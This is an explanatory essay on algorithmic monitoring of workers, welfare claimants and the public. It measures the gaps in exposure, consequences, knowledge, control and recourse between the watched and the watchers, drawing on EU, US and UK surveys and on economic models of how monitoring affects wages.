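# Who is monitored by algorithms, who controls the monitoring, and why it matters

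## What algorithmic monitoring is and how to measure the gap between watched and watchers

Algorithmic monitoring is the use of software to collect data on people and record, score or flag their behaviour. Employers use it to track working hours, output and movement. Welfare agencies use it to pick out claimants whose payments may be wrong, and police forces use it to search crowds and traffic for people they want to find. Foremen, inspectors and constables did this before computers. Software makes it cheap to monitor whole populations continuously, and it shifts part of the judgment about whom to act against from front-line staff to whoever configures the system.

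The people monitored by algorithms and the people who control the monitoring are rarely equal. Monitoring asymmetry is the difference between them in exposure, consequences, knowledge, control and recourse. It is relevant to a larger worry about AI-enabled power concentration, in which AI lets a small group make decisions that others previously shared or checked. Monitoring is one area where people can already observe this shift, if they can measure it.

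### From data to consequence

Algorithmic monitoring has five steps. First, a sensor or program collects data. Second, a model or simple rule turns the data into a score, often a risk score, which is a number used to rank people or places for investigation. Third, if the score crosses a threshold, the system flags the case, selecting it for human or automatic action. Fourth, an official or the software makes a decision. Fifth, the decision has a consequence for somebody.

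In an invented but ordinary case, a handheld scanner in a warehouse logs the time of every item a worker picks. Software works out each worker's hourly rate and flags anyone who falls below target for three shifts running. A supervisor goes through the list and warns the worker, who loses a bonus.

In a benefits office, a program links each claim to tax and address records and gives it a risk score. The highest-scoring claims go to an investigator, who suspends one of them until the claimant sends more documents, and the claimant misses a month's rent.

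A camera on a shopping street captures faces, and software measures how closely each one resembles the faces on a watchlist. A watchlist is the set of people whose faces or number plates a police system searches for. If the match is close, the system alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to stop the person. That person may be arrested, or may lose ten minutes and feel some embarrassment.

Separating the steps helps because things go wrong at different points and different people are responsible for them. The address record may be out of date, the threshold may be too low, or the investigator may approve whatever appears on the screen. *The Scored Society*, by the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale (2014), divides the process into four stages. The first three are gathering data, generating a score and disseminating it, according to the summary reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Essay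 of the Day*. *Worker management through AI* (2024) adopts a definition of AI-based worker management from EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. That definition starts with data gathering, often in real time, and ends with a system that "makes automated or semi-automated decisions or provides information for decision-makers". It therefore includes systems that only provide information, which can shape what happens to people even when a human signs every decision.

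In workplaces, algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring or evaluating. It overlaps with digital monitoring, but an employer can log when staff arrive without using software to act on the log. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37% of surveyed EU workers had their hours digitally monitored and 24% had their working time allocated automatically. Physical monitoring tracks workers' bodies and movements, by camera, sensor or vehicle GPS. Activity monitoring tracks what they do on computers and phones, such as keystrokes, calls, emails and web use. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the same survey and found that physical monitoring was consistently associated with worse working conditions,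 whether or not algorithmic management was present. Activity monitoring showed modest or no such associations. These findings are correlations, but they are a good reason to distinguish between the terms.

### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property the system looks for. Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit claimants, or 2,000 people, were overpaid. If the system finds 60% of them, it makes 1,200 correct flags and misses 800 people. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000 claimants, it produces 4,900 false positives.

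The investigators therefore receive 6,100 names, of which 1,200 are right. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 1,200 divided by 6,100, or about 20%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *t* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

An agency could reasonably call this system a success, because the software finds about ten times as many overpayments as the 122 expected among 6,100 names drawn at random. But four out of five people on the list were paid correctly. Even a correct flag shows only that someone was overpaid, possibly through the agency's own mistake, and does not establish fraud.

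Precision depends on both the system and the population. The same software's precision rises to 75% where 20% of claimants have been overpaid. A much more accurate system, with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, still produces about 100 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones when it scans 100,000 passers-by, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. The base rate is therefore the number a buyer most needs, and a vendor who quotes only a detection rate or a false positive rate has left it out.

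False positives can also fall more heavily on one group than another even when precision is the same for both. For example, the 100,000 claimants might fall into two equal groups, with overpayments three times as common in Group A as in Group B, and the system might find 60% of the overpayments in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
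| Overpayments | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| False flags | 3,675 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| Precision | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| False positive rate | 7.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

In each group, about one in five flagged claimants has been overpaid, but a correctly paid claimant in Group A is three times as likely to be investigated as one in Group B. The agency could adjust the system so that both groups have a false positive rate of 5%. Precision would then be 27% in Group A and 11% in Group B, so a flag would be much weaker evidence of overpayment in Group B. As long as the base rates differ and the system finds the same share of real cases in each group, a system that makes any false flags cannot equalise both precision and the false positive rate, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

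Another difficulty is that agencies learn base rates largely from their own past checks. If investigators have always looked harder at Group A, they will have found more cases there, and a model trained on their files will reproduce the pattern. Citron and Pasquale describe a version of this in American credit scoring. Discrimination can make it harder for people to pay their bills, and the scoring model then treats their late payments as neutral evidence of unreliability.

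### The five parts of the gap

The arithmetic describes errors, but not who bears them, who knows about them or who can change the settings. Answering those questions requires dividing monitoring asymmetry into measurable parts.

Exposure is about whom the system watches and how intrusively. One can measure it by the share of each group that is monitored, the hours per day, and the kinds of data collected. A continuous record of someone's location, for example, is more intrusive than a clock-in time. The comparison has to include the people who do the monitoring. If an employer logs every pause by a warehouse picker and nothing about the manager who sets the pace, the picker is more exposed than the manager.

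The consequences of a flag for the person flagged can be measured by the money they lose, the days they go without payment or the time they spend under arrest. These can be compared with what the agency or firm that raised the flag loses if it was wrong, which will often be nothing.

Knowledge covers whether people know that monitoring takes place, what data it uses and how the data become a score. People can know some of this without knowing the rest. Under the American law that Citron and Pasquale described in 2014, consumers could inspect their credit records, demand corrections and buy their score, along with four "key factors" behind it. But credit bureaus did not have to reveal how much each factor counted, and the method for turning a history into a score was a trade secret. A borrower with a debt sixty days overdue could not tell whether paying it off would raise the score. Watchers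 can lack knowledge too. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), based on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, reports that managers worried about unclear accountability and about not being able to follow the tools' logic. Vendors presumably have some of the knowledge that these managers lack.

Control means the power to choose what the system looks for, set its targets and thresholds, and switch it off. In the benefits example, whoever sets the threshold decides how many correctly paid people will get a letter. Control also includes repurposing, which means using data or a system for something other than its original purpose. One can measure control by listing who can change each setting and whose consent they need, then checking whether anyone outside that list has ever forced a change.

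Recourse is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, contest it and have it reversed. Legal rights don't guarantee it. US rules required lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, yet Citron and Pasquale found few cases under the relevant anti-discrimination law, which they attributed to litigation costing more than most claims are worth. Useful measures of recourse are the share of flagged people who receive notice, the share who appeal, and how long a reversal takes. The success rate of appeals is of little use by itself if hardly anyone appeals.

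A system can be equal on one of these parts and very unequal on another, because each is set by a separate decision. Everyone who walks past a street camera has the same exposure, but only people on the watchlist, or people who resemble them, face a consequence. If an employer put identical cameras over the warehouse floor and the manager's office, exposure would be equal, but the manager would still be the one who can view the footage and dismiss people. The parts also depend on one another. A generous right of appeal does little for a claimant who never learns that a flag caused the delay. A single asymmetry score would therefore mislead, because nobody has a principled way to choose the weights it would need, and a gain in knowledge could hide a loss of control.

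### Earlier answers: the inspection house and the open camera

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought he had solved the problem of unwatched watchers with a building. His *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787, describes an "inspection-house" that his brother had designed and proposes it for prisons, factories, workhouses, hospitals and schools. Cells line the rim of a circular building, each with a window at the back and an open grating at the front. The inspector sits in a central lodge behind blinds, and partitions inside the lodge keep light from showing whether anyone is there. The essence of the plan was the inspector's central position, combined with ways of "seeing without being seen". Bentham wanted inmates always to feel that someone might be watching. He also wanted them actually watched as much as possible, because he expected them to test the regime with small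 transgressions and soon learn whether it was lax.

He then asked who would guard the guards. The head keeper could watch the under-keepers from the lodge as easily as the prisoners, which Bentham thought would protect prisoners from abuse by subordinates. A visiting magistrate could see the whole prison at once instead of opening nine hundred cells one by one. The doors would also be open to the public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". The plan therefore exposed keepers as well as prisoners to observation, but the head keeper still ran the prison, and the inmates' protection depended on what visitors and magistrates chose to do about what they saw.

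The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the building famous as a model of modern power. In *Panopticism*, a chapter of a book first published in 1975, Foucault (1995) argues that the important effect is on the inmate, who knows he may be observed at any moment but can never verify it, and so begins to police himself. Intermittent watching can have a permanent effect, and it hardly matters who sits in the tower. Foucault did mention Bentham's open doors, although the standard English translation garbles the "tribunal" phrase, as Semple (1992) points out in *Foucault and Bentham*. The mechanism Foucault describes works only on people who know they may be watched, so it fits a warehouse picker with a target rate on the scanner much better than a benefit claimant who has never heard of a risk score.

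Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who built wearable cameras, wanted people to observe the organisations that observe them. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, coined their title for this practice from the French for "below" and "to watch". In 2001 Mann and his students walked through the streets, shops and malls of a Canadian city wearing conspicuous cameras and displays. Passers-by seldom minded, but shop staff and guards often did, especially in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellers. Their objections faded when the wearer claimed to be unable to stop the camera or to be following a boss's orders. When the performers asked who was responsible for the shops' cameras, clerks deferred to managers, managers to head office, and head office to insurers. These were performances staged by the equipment's inventor, not a controlled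 experiment, but the deferrals illustrate how hard it can be to find out who controls monitoring. Mann and colleagues also conceded that if everyone watches everyone, the result may serve the existing power structure.

The science-fiction writer David Brin was more hopeful. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he imagined two cities with the same cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the camera control room. Brin argued that laws could no longer keep the cameras out, so the remaining choice was who would have access to them.

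The security technologist Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that mutual disclosure fails when the two sides start with unequal power. In *Privacy and Power*, he gives the example of a police officer who demands identification. The officer can use your name to search databases, open a record or add you to a watchlist, but you can do nothing comparable with the officer's name. Schneier therefore favoured openness for governments and privacy for everyone else. Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answered that elites would write the exceptions to any such rule, and that citizens can make up for individual weakness by pooling their influence in unions and campaign groups. Brin also asserted, without figures, that judges always throw out the arrests of people who record the police.

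Schneier seems right on the narrow point that equal visibility changes exposure and knowledge but leaves control and consequences as they were. Brin's answer relies on organisations that can turn knowledge into pressure, and whether they exist is a separate question in each setting. In Schneier's own best example, a secret recording helped a suspect because he had a lawyer and a court that would hear it. New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in 2005, and he recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After Crespo's lawyers put the recording into evidence, prosecutors cut their offer from fifteen years to seven, and the detective faced a perjury indictment.

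## Who is monitored at work

Large surveys only partly support campaigners' frequent claim that employers watch their lowest-paid workers most closely. Low earners are hardly more likely than high earners to report some form of monitoring, and people in the most basic jobs report less of it than managers do. But employers track the location and pace of manual workers much more than those of office staff, whose computers they monitor instead.

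### Pay and occupation in Europe

The most detailed evidence comes from AIM-WORK, the European Commission survey behind the earlier findings on physical and activity monitoring. Interviewers phoned 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025 and asked whether their employer used digital tools for each of nine kinds of monitoring. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that only recording hours and recording entry and exit were common among employees. Rates in some occupations were far from the average.

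| Share reporting that their employer monitors | All employees | Lorry drivers | Police officers | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | 56% | 43% | 55% |
| Entry, exit or movement, e.g. by swipe card | 36% | 32% | 39% | 50% |
| Activity, by camera | 14% | 25% | 34% | 31% |
| Internet use | 14% | 6% | 33% | 29% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | 5% | 18% | 27% |
| Keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% | 10% | 14% | 28% |
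| Vehicle location | 8% | 60% | 26% | 4% |
| Social media or public online activity | 7% | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Location, by workplace sensor | 4% | 32% | 12% | 5% |

Drivers, police officers and tellers each report about 2.4 monitoring practices on average, against roughly 1.5 for all employees, but the practices differ. Haulage firms track where their lorries are and have little interest in drivers' emails, while banks have the opposite priorities. Police officers report a good deal of both kinds of monitoring. The samples of police officers (240) and tellers (131) are small, so a difference of a few points between these columns means little.

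Among broad occupational groups, machine operators and drivers had the highest average, at 1.80 monitoring practices. Technicians and clerks averaged 1.50, professionals 1.45, managers 1.43, service workers 1.39 and skilled trades workers 1.35. Workers in elementary occupations, which include cleaners and labourers, had the lowest average, at 1.05. These jobs are usually among the worst paid, so monitoring does not rise steadily as pay falls.

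One reason may be that employers need equipment to monitor people, and a cleaner working alone in a private flat may not carry any. Domestic cleaning was among the sectors with the least physical and activity monitoring. But a lack of devices can't be the whole explanation, because employees who used no digital tools still reported 1.28 monitoring practices on average, presumably because cameras and door systems can monitor people who don't have a computer.

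The figure for managers may also be too high. Interviewers asked what the employer does, so a manager could answer yes because the firm monitors the manager's staff. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues raise this doubt when they combine monitoring with automated management. If many managers answered this way, their own exposure is lower than 1.43 and the gap between them and machine operators is wider than it looks.

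Income is a weak predictor of monitoring at work. Physical monitoring is slightly more common among people with lower incomes, with a correlation of −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Income therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation in physical monitoring. The correlations are even closer to zero for activity monitoring (0.03) and the recording of hours and entry (−0.01). Whether someone drives a lorry predicts location tracking much better than their income does.

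Averages by pay also combine two very different groups of low earners. About 6% of employees use no digital tools at work, and they had the lowest incomes in one of the survey's comparisons. Another 2% experience physical monitoring, activity monitoring, automated instructions and automated evaluation all at once, and they also had low pay. Some badly paid workers are therefore under intense surveillance, but they are a small minority of the low-paid.

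Differences between countries can be much larger. Half of employees in Romania reported being monitored by camera, as did 49% in Malta and 47% in Bulgaria, compared with 5% in Germany, Austria and Sweden. Wages in Romania and Bulgaria are well below those in Germany, so the link between low income and physical monitoring may partly reflect differences between countries rather than between richer and poorer workers in the same country. The published correlations cover the EU as a whole, so they cannot be used to separate these two effects.

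Automated management follows a similar pattern. A quarter of employees said software allocated their working time, 21% said it allocated their tasks, 13% said it awarded them points or prizes, and 12% said it ranked them against colleagues. Only 5% said it set their pace. When Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues adjusted for occupation, industry, firm size and other factors, the largest differences were again between countries, and Poland and Spain had the highest levels. Workers in elementary jobs still reported less automated management than service workers did.

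### Pay and race in the United States

American workers report more monitoring, and it varies as little with pay. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports on the National Survey of Workplace Technology, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,273 workers in July 2024. About 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. The most common form was monitoring of work phones, tablets and computers. Cameras, productivity tracking and location tracking each affected between 27% and 45% of workers. About a third said an automated system assigned their schedule at least some of the time, and about a third said the same of their tasks.

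The share of workers reporting any monitoring was similar at every level of earnings and education, but the forms of monitoring vary between groups, as they do in Europe. A lawyer whose firm logs laptop use and a warehouse picker whose scanner times every item both count as monitored.

Race made a much bigger difference. Among Black workers, 82% reported monitoring, compared with 73% of Hispanic and 65% of White workers. The gap was wider for automated scheduling, at 52%, 46% and 30% respectively. Equitable Growth attributes these differences to the occupations and industries in which Black and Hispanic people tend to work. That may well explain the inequality, but it doesn't make it any smaller. Because monitoring hardly varied with earnings, lower average pay alone cannot explain the racial gap.

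The sample is small for comparing racial and ethnic groups. If about one respondent in eight was Black, roughly the share in the US workforce, the 82% figure comes from around 160 people and has a margin of error of about six points. The 17-point gap between Black and White workers is too large to dismiss as chance, but the eight-point gap between Hispanic and White workers is much less certain.

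Monitoring varied more with employer size than with any other characteristic reported. In organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 88% reported monitoring, compared with 43% in those with fewer than ten. Among union members, 85% reported monitoring, compared with 64% of non-members. Unions are strongest in government and large organisations, where monitoring is also common, so this difference is not evidence that unions increase monitoring.

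Results from California look quite different, probably because the researchers asked a narrower question. In *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, Mac, Yelin and colleagues analysed a 2022–2023 survey of 4,014 people. Among respondents who had worked in the past week or month, 38% agreed that the person or business they worked for kept track of how quickly they completed their tasks.

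People with a high-school education or less were about twice as likely to report speed monitoring as people with graduate degrees. It was reported by 53% of workers in manual and skilled trade jobs and 28% of managers, business staff, engineers, lawyers and similar professionals. In-person workers were more likely to report it than remote workers (43% against 32%), despite the publicity about software that monitors people at home. Union membership made no difference to how often workers reported it.

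The California question doesn't mention software, which is a drawback because a supervisor with a stopwatch would also count. But it covers a kind of monitoring that matters to workers throughout the day, and it gives the common claim much stronger support. The racial gap was smaller than in the national survey. Hispanic workers reported the most speed monitoring, at 42%, and White workers the least, at 33%. When Mac and colleagues counted only workers who strongly agreed, the shares were highest among Black workers (20%) and Hispanic workers (19%), compared with 12% among Asian and Pacific Islander workers.

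### Britain's estimates of risk

The most prominent British figures are inferred from the kinds of jobs people do. In research announced in *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, assumed that employers are more likely to monitor workers who have little autonomy, low-skilled jobs or no union. It then used a large household survey to find out who those workers are. It found that 26% of Black workers were in low-autonomy jobs and 42% in low-skilled ones. HR Grapevine's *Black workers at ‘significantly greater risk’ of invasive workplace surveillance* (2025) gives the corresponding figures as 21% and 34% for White workers and 19% and 32% for Asian workers.

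Black employees were at lower risk on the third factor, as The Independent reported that they had greater union representation. The method has also produced inconsistent results for men and women. IPPR (2023) concluded that women in the private sector were at higher risk, but two years later its researchers found that men were at higher risk on all three factors. Both analyses found that young workers were at high risk.

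More fundamentally, the surveys that did ask about monitoring give little support to the assumptions. In Europe, workers in elementary jobs reported the fewest monitoring practices. In the American survey, union members reported more monitoring than non-members, and in California they reported the same amount of speed monitoring. IPPR's *Watching me, watching you* acknowledged "prominent data gaps" about who is affected and to what extent, and a household survey without questions on monitoring cannot fill them. Black workers in Britain may still be more exposed, as they are in the United States, but finding out would require a survey that asks them about monitoring.

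### Platform, insecure and self-employed workers

General surveys are poor at finding delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, the workers many readers associate with management by algorithm. In AIM-WORK, 2.9% of workers had earned money through a digital labour platform in the previous year, and only a fifth of those had platform work as their main job. The questions on monitoring concern people's main job, so the survey could classify the conditions of only about one in ten platform workers. It is good evidence that software now manages many people who have never worked for a platform, but it contains very little about how platforms treat their own workers.

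In a California survey, 59% of people whose jobs, clients and pay come through an app said that someone tracked their speed. So did 57% of contingent workers (those who cannot stay in their job for as long as they wish), compared with 27% of people with a single permanent, full-time, year-round day job. These gaps are wider than any between racial groups in the survey. Job insecurity may therefore predict speed monitoring better than race does, though the two overlap and the published figures do not adjust for this.

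Self-employment alone does not indicate close monitoring. In California, 38% of independent contractors reported that their speed was monitored, which was the average rate. In Europe, the self-employed reported much less monitoring than employees. A client or other business recorded the hours of 18% of them and the entry and exit of 7%, and no other practice affected more than 7%.

But automated management was nearly as common among the self-employed as among employees. Software allocated working time for 20% of the self-employed and tasks for 18%. Their experiences were also more polarised. Over half used digital tools but experienced little or no monitoring or automated management, compared with a third of employees. Yet 4.4% experienced all the main types of monitoring and automated management at once, about twice the share among employees, and another 10% combined physical monitoring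 with automated instructions.

Some of these self-employed people may simply be using software to manage themselves, like a plumber with a scheduling app. The survey questions could not distinguish this from taking orders from a client's software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues accept this but think the figures plausibly reflect a surprising degree of dependence on outside control. Outside control seems the likelier explanation for people who experience all of these practices at once, because few people would install so much surveillance on themselves.

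### What employers say they use

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also asked the managers in its employer survey which tools their firms used. The polling firm Ipsos interviewed managers at 6,047 firms, in workplaces with at least 20 people, between June and August 2024. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share was 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

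These totals conceal most of what separates the countries. The researchers asked about 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to detecting fatigue, and one was enough for a firm to count as an adopter. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers said that their firm provided ten or more of the 15 tools. European firms most often had three to five. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, sets out the figures for individual uses:

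| Share of firms using software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Maintain a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

In Japan, only 1% of firms used software for sanctions, compared with 67% in the United States. These figures include software that supports a manager's decision as well as software that makes it, so the American figure is not the share of firms that let software dismiss workers on its own. Still, an American worker is far more likely than a European one to have an employer that uses software to help decide whom to punish. The OECD attributes the gap to differences in regulation.

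The US figures may be inflated. Instruction, monitoring and evaluation tools each had a reported adoption rate of 90%, and very few firms had fewer than eight of the 15 tools. Such uniform answers could mean that some managers agreed to whatever was on the list, though that would hardly be enough to produce a sixteenfold gap in the use of sanctions.

### Why workers and managers give different answers

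Managers usually report more technology than workers do, and much of the difference arises because surveys of managers count firms while surveys of workers count people. Suppose there are ten firms with 100 workers each, and eight of them put tracking software in the vans of 20 drivers. A survey of managers would find that 80% of firms track their workers, while a survey of workers would find that 160 out of 1,000, or 16%, are tracked. The OECD also left out workplaces with fewer than 20 people, which probably include many of the least monitored.

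Estimates also depend on how algorithmic management is defined. A study for the European Commission by the research agency Visionary Analytics found it in a quarter of Europe's workplaces, according to Euronews (Desmarais, 2025), compared with the OECD's figure of about eight in ten. The study counted software that automates decisions managers traditionally made, while the OECD also includes tools that only collect data about workers, such as electronic timesheets.

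Workers and managers can also both give inaccurate answers. Workers cannot report monitoring they don't know about, and some probably suspect monitoring that isn't there. Managers may not know about systems that the IT or security department runs, and they have reason to describe their firm's practices favorably. Worker surveys are therefore better for learning what people experience, and employer surveys for learning what firms have bought.

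The OECD's European figures for sanctions may be too low. In AIM-WORK, 16% of employees in Spain, 11% in France, 5% in Italy and 3% in Germany said that a low rating could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts. The simple average is about 9%, twice the share of firms in those countries whose managers reported using software for sanctions. Similarly, about 12% of employees there said that software ranked them against colleagues, while managers reported leaderboards at 7% of firms. Large employers could explain some of the gap, since a big firm counts once in a survey of firms but many times in a survey of workers. Managers may also see a cancelled shift as scheduling when the worker sees it as punishment. Even if the true European figure were 9%, the American one would be seven times as high.

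### Beyond exposure

Workers at different pay levels are roughly equally likely to be monitored in some way, but their exposure to physical and speed monitoring differs. The other parts of monitoring asymmetry are harder to measure with surveys, but the available evidence mostly shows wider gaps.

The consequences of monitoring differ between countries, as the figures on sanctions show, and between secure and insecure workers. In California, 42% of contingent workers feared losing their job if they worked too slowly or took a break, compared with 17% of those in traditional jobs. These figures measure fear rather than actual dismissals, and people with short contracts have other reasons to worry. But the same record of slow work is more dangerous to someone whose employer can let their contract lapse.

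Only about half of the European employees who reported monitoring said their employer had explicitly told them about it. The share was above 60% in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland, where monitoring is heavy, and below half in Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, where it is lighter. These figures leave out workers who don't know they are monitored, so the real share of monitored workers who have been told must be lower.

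Among American workers, 42% thought that their organisation used monitoring to protect health and safety, 31% to discipline workers and 18% to discourage them from discussing problems at work. Union members were more likely to name health and safety (65%, against 37% of non-members), which may be because unions get employers to use the technology better or to explain it better.

The clearest inequality is in control. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved, crediting better information, greater speed and more autonomy. In AIM-WORK, workers under automated management reported slightly less autonomy than other workers. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms claimed to consult people about the software, and that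 they mainly consulted managers.

These surveys are least informative about recourse. Nearly 90% of managers told the OECD that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as an audit, a complaints channel or, most commonly, guidelines for using the software. A firm with guidelines but no way to appeal would count as having a safeguard, and the figure does not show how many workers have had a decision reversed.

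## What workplace monitoring does to pay, effort and bargaining power

Economic theory predicts that employers who can see more of what their workers do can pay them less for the same effort. Few researchers have tested this directly, because most studies of monitoring measure stress and performance rather than wages. Those studies suggest that monitoring makes work somewhat more stressful and, on average, does little to improve performance. In a field experiment on Kenyan minibuses, monitoring clearly benefited employers but had mixed results for workers.

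### From a measurement to a sanction

An employer can use the pick rate from a warehouse scanner to set a target for pickers. Software can also rank them by that rate, from fastest to slowest, and the employer can sanction those near the bottom with a warning or the loss of a shift. None of this requires new scanners.

The effect of monitoring on workers depends a lot on how the employer sets the target. Suppose five pickers handle 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, and the employer warns anyone below the average of 100. The two slowest speed up to 100 to avoid a warning. That raises the average to 106, so three people are now below it, including one who was safe before and has not slowed down. With a fixed target of 100, all five would have been safe. A target tied to the average rises whenever slow workers speed up to meet it, and someone will always miss it unless everybody works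 at the same speed.

*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) takes its title from a Reddit post that describes this spiral in warehouses, delivery firms and call centres. According to the post, workers sacrifice quality and safety to improve their times, and then face even less realistic expectations. Sum and colleagues analysed 200 posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten employees and managers. Workers said that tracking caused stress, reduced their productivity and made their managers more suspicious of them. People who complain online are not a random sample of workers, so the study helps explain how the spiral works but cannot show how common it is.

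### Why better detection can lower pay

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked how much an employer must pay to prevent shirking when it cannot watch everyone all the time. The threat of dismissal works only if workers have something to lose. Someone who could walk into an identical job the next day would have no reason to fear it. In their model, workers therefore make an effort only if the wage satisfies this condition:

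*w* ≥ *w̄* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*b*/*u* + *r*)

Here *w* is the wage, *w̄* is a person's income while unemployed, and *e* is the cost of effort to the worker, expressed in money. The detection rate, *q*, is the chance per year that the employer catches a shirker. If *q* is 0.25, a shirker goes four years on average before being caught. People leave their jobs for other reasons at rate *b*, the unemployment rate is *u*, and workers discount the future at rate *r*.

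The first two terms compensate the worker for giving up benefits and for making an effort. The third is a premium that makes the job worth keeping. If the employer rarely catches anyone shirking, the premium has to be large, so that even a small risk of dismissal is worth avoiding. It also has to be larger when unemployment is low, because a dismissed worker will soon find another job.

Suppose that *e* is 10 and *w̄* is 20. If 2% of workers leave their jobs each year, unemployment is 5% and the discount rate is 10%, then *b*/*u* + *r* is 0.5. The required wage at two detection rates is:

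- *q* = 0.25: 20 + 10 + (10/0.25) × 0.5 = 50
- *q* = 1: 20 + 10 + (10/1) × 0.5 = 35

Better detection cuts the premium from 20 to 5, although each worker does the same amount of work as before. The employer would pay up to 15 per worker for monitoring software that doesn't increase what each worker produces.

The wage of 35 assumes that unemployment stays at 5%. In the full model, cheaper labour leads firms to hire more people, and lower unemployment pushes the required wage partly back up. If unemployment fell to 4%, the required wage would be 36. Better detection therefore lowers wages but creates jobs, so some unemployed people gain. In one version of the model, Shapiro and Stiglitz found that firms would still monitor more than is good for society, and that a tax on monitoring would help.

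The model also assumes that employers never dismiss a diligent worker by mistake. Such mistakes weaken the incentive to work hard, because diligent workers can lose their jobs too. If the employer in the example also wrongly dismissed 2% of its diligent workers each year, the required wage would be about 39 instead of 35, based on an extension of the same equations. Employers therefore have some financial reason to avoid errors, but only if workers know that the errors happen.

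### When monitored workers gain

*A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) applies similar reasoning to inequality. It calls technological change "power-biased" when the change makes some workers easier to monitor and so reduces their power relative to others. For example, before the 1980s, employers of truck drivers usually had only a vague idea of where their drivers were. Satellite tracking let them find and remove slack from the schedule, although the job required the same skills as before. If drivers' relative pay then fell, an economist might wrongly conclude that the market valued their skills less.

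The model has two groups of workers who are identical until firms become better at monitoring one of them. The effect depends on how easily firms can substitute one group's work for the other's (the elasticity of substitution). The table shows simulation results, with wages given as multiples of the unemployment benefit.

| Ease of substitution (elasticity) | Effort of closely monitored group | Their wage | Their unemployment rate | Wage of other group |
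|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| Fairly easy (1) | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| Difficult (0.5) | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| Very difficult (0.09) | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

When monitored workers work harder, firms in effect get more labour from each of them. If that labour can replace other staff, firms want more of it, and the monitored workers' pay rises. But if a warehouse needs a fixed number of items picked for each manager, faster picking mainly means it needs fewer pickers.

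Skott and Guy think substitution is usually difficult, because estimates for workers with different skill levels suggest it is. In the "difficult" row, the monitored group's effort rises by about half and its wage by only 4%, while the other group's wage rises by about half. These figures depend on the values Skott and Guy chose for the simulation, so they only illustrate what could happen. They also show that monitoring does not always lower the pay of the people it targets.

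### An experiment with Kenyan minibuses

Monitoring can also help workers if it allows a better contract. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) tested this on privately owned minibuses in Kenya. Owners hire drivers informally and set a daily revenue target. The driver hands over the target amount and keeps any fares above it, while the owner pays for repairs. Drivers therefore have a reason to speed and to go off-road around traffic.

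The researchers fitted 255 minibuses with devices that recorded location, hours, distance and safety violations, then randomly chose which owners could see the data over six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the devices, so the experiment measures the effect of giving owners the information rather than of having a tracker on board.

UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) summarises the results. Owners with access to the data lowered their targets by about 5%. Their drivers took fewer risks, which cut repair costs by roughly 45% and raised profits by almost 14% by the fourth month. Drivers spent about 10% more hours on the road to bring in the same revenue, so revenue per hour fell by about 9%. Many drivers in the industry already work 14-hour days. Yet 98% said they preferred driving with the device, because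 it improved their relationship with the owner.

An earlier working paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), reported a worse outcome for drivers. It estimated that monitoring reduced the long-run value of the job to a driver by $31, or about 7%, while the owner gained about $41. On those figures, about three-quarters of the owner's gain came at the driver's expense.

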